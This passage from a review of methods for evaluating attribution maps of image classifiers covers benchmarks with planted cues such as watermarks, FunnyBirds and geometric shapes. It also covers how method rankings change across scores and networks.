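Networks trained with higher learning rates had a smaller background share and were more accurate. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that high learning rates help partly by making networks rely less on spurious features, and that this also holds for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet.

The evidence is better for the artificial datasets. One contains coloured digits whose colour usually indicates the label in the training set but not in the test set. A ResNet18's test accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%, with higher learning rates giving higher accuracy. Test accuracy directly measures reliance on colour here, because a network that followed the colour would get many test images wrong. On images with two digits, the attribution also agreed with a measure based on the network's internal responses.

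A researcher's conclusion about what an ImageNet network relies on depends on which maps they use. With only the misleading map in the goldfinch example, a researcher would estimate the network's reliance on the background at 20% instead of 60%. A change in learning rate could also alter how concentrated a map is without changing what the network uses. Similarly, networks trained to resist tiny pixel changes have cleaner maps than ordinary ones but don't rely less on the background.

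The same networks still need to be tested with a background swap. If high learning rates reduce reliance on the background, networks trained at those rates should have a smaller background gap. Testing several networks trained at each rate would show whether the background share predicts the gap. The masks also need checking, because the standard pretrained DeepLabV3 recognises only 20 kinds of object. If Barsbey and colleagues used that version, it would have labelled an accordion, for example, as background.

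DeepLift, another attribution method, produced similar maps on CIFAR-10. This similarity is weak support, because DeepLift also compares the photograph with a baseline and may produce the same errors.

### Tests with known answers

In 2019, Yang and Kim published one of the first tests of explanation methods in which part of the correct answer is known. They pasted objects onto scenes and trained two networks on the same pictures, one to name the object and one to name the scene. A pasted dog should matter more to the object network, so a good method should give it more weight there. The test doesn't require knowing the dog's exact importance, only which network should use it more. Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others to mark irrelevant features as important.

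FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, uses computer-drawn birds. A program can redraw a bird without its beak or wings, leaving no hole in the image to fill, and the change in the network's output gives the importance of the missing part. According to Domeniconi and colleagues, the FunnyBirds score averages three things: whether the explanation includes the necessary parts, whether its values match the changes in output, and whether it marks the right parts when it explains a different class. Importance is measured only for whole parts, so FunnyBirds can't show which pixels of a beak matter.

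Domeniconi and colleagues used FunnyBirds and their own pictures of geometric shapes to test the *scores*. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks and measured how well each score agreed with the answer key. Average Drop agreed least on both datasets. On the shapes, the best was their own score, ARCC, which is

3 / (1/ROAD + 1/stability + 1/compactness)

Stability here means the similarity between a photograph's map and a second map, made after multiplying the photograph by the first map. Compactness is higher when less of the map is active. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

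ARCC's advantage may not carry over to ImageNet. ARCC rewards compact maps, which suits the shapes because many of them are very small, but ImageNet objects often fill much of the frame. If a network uses a wide stretch of sky, an accurate map will be broad, and ARCC would penalise that map.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a translucent watermark in photographs of cats and dogs. They trained convolutional networks under three conditions:

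- The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it predicted the class.
- It was on half the pictures of each animal, so it predicted nothing.
- It never appeared.

The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. When the watermark no longer predicted the class, their score for separating cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Clark and colleagues then made maps of marked and unmarked test images with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. On marked images, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance under all three conditions. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had predicted the class or been evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3%. The maps looked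 much like the output of a simple edge detector.

The researchers also reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that dark pixels had high values. This keeps all the information in the picture, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. Yet with some methods, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to the area it covered. For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline is a likely reason.

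The experiment shows that a map that highlights a watermark is poor evidence that the network *learned* to use it. This may be why maps highlighted the "garbage truck" watermark in ImageNet although it had little effect on predictions. The maps may still be right, because a network that has never seen a watermark may react to one, and the third group's score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had the watermark. To find out whether the maps were wrong, Clark and colleagues would have to compare each map with the change in output when the watermark is removed.

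Another test with a planted cue had a more encouraging result. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to use a white square in the corner as a sign of "automobile". It classified 98.0% of the marked test set correctly but only 63.0% of the clean one. On marked images, the map's highest point fell in that corner 96% of the time for the plain gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean images, the figures were 56% and 92%. The corner can matter even without the square, because the square's absence may count as evidence against "automobile". However, a cue that always occupies the same 5-by-5-pixel corner is much easier to find than a feeder that could be anywhere.

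### More natural pictures, less certain answers

Researchers can avoid pasted cues by choosing real photographs that contain a known bias. *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* (Balayn, 2023) provides several such sets from ImageNet. One contains ambulances and vans, and four contain lobsters, sharks and trout, sampled in different ways to create different biases. The sets include maps from one model, with human annotations of what the maps highlight.

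These pictures are more realistic than shapes or drawn birds. The sampling ensures that a cue predicts the label, but a network may not use that cue. An experimenter would have to measure whether it does before using these sets to judge whether an explanation map is correct.

That measurement can favour one of the methods under test. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) adapted three ImageNet networks to faces and everyday scenes. To make an answer key, they blacked out a concept, such as a smile, and recorded how far the class probability fell. Their own method, which also hides concepts and records the fall in probability, agreed best with the key. TCAV's rank correlations with the key were only 0.19 to 0.32 on faces and 0.03 to 0.12 on scenes. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between their method and the key could inflate their result, and they ran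 another experiment to address this. The black filler may also have affected the key.

The artificial tests are most useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't find the only useful shape in a picture, there is little reason to trust it on ImageNet photos. Passing is weaker evidence that a method works on ImageNet, because networks trained on it may combine several overlapping cues, some of which have no clear location.

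### Do the rankings hold?

Even on one network, the ranking of methods depends on the score. The table shows some of Nishankar and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of a photograph. The faithfulness estimate removes 448 pixels at a time and measures how well the map's values match the changes in output. Nishankar and colleagues did not calculate the share inside the mask for RISE and LIME.

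| Method | Pointing game | Share inside the mask | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.229 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.082 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.107 |
| LIME | 0.94 | – | 0.015 |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.138 |
| RISE | 0.82 | – | 0.170 |

Grad-CAM does well on all three. RISE ties for last in the pointing game but comes third of eleven on the faithfulness estimate. LIME comes second to last on that estimate despite its good pointing score.

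Faithfulness correlation, a similar score, couldn't separate the methods. Its averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 across all the networks. A likely reason is that each step changed only 224 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels, which may hardly affect the output.

Rankings also change with the network. Between pairs of the eight networks, the pointing-game rankings had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since many methods are nearly tied on ResNet-50. But Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the score of a random point, is too large to dismiss as noise. Domeniconi and colleagues found similar changes with ARCC on ImageNet photographs. DeepLift scored highest of the existing methods on VGG11 (0.54) but had one of the lowest scores on Swin-Tiny (0.07).

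Other comparisons also find that the ranking of methods depends on the score. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion give different rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the best method on one faithfulness score was often the worst on another. On satellite images, occlusion came first on the faithfulness estimate, while Grad-CAM and DeepLift tied for first on a score based on removing whole segments.

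Scores do sometimes agree. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations of models that read documents, found that five faithfulness scores ranked methods similarly, while two others correlated with none of the rest. But if scores all remove parts of the input and could share the same errors, their agreement is only limited confirmation. The new method in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* also came first or second on every reported score for two networks on ImageNet, although those scores included overlap with the object.

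A ranking from ImageNet is therefore most useful to someone who has the same kind of network and the same question. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a ResNet-50 uses bird feeders could add cues about the size of a feeder to a ResNet-50's training images, confirm that the network uses them by measuring the effects of removing them, and choose the method whose maps best match those effects.
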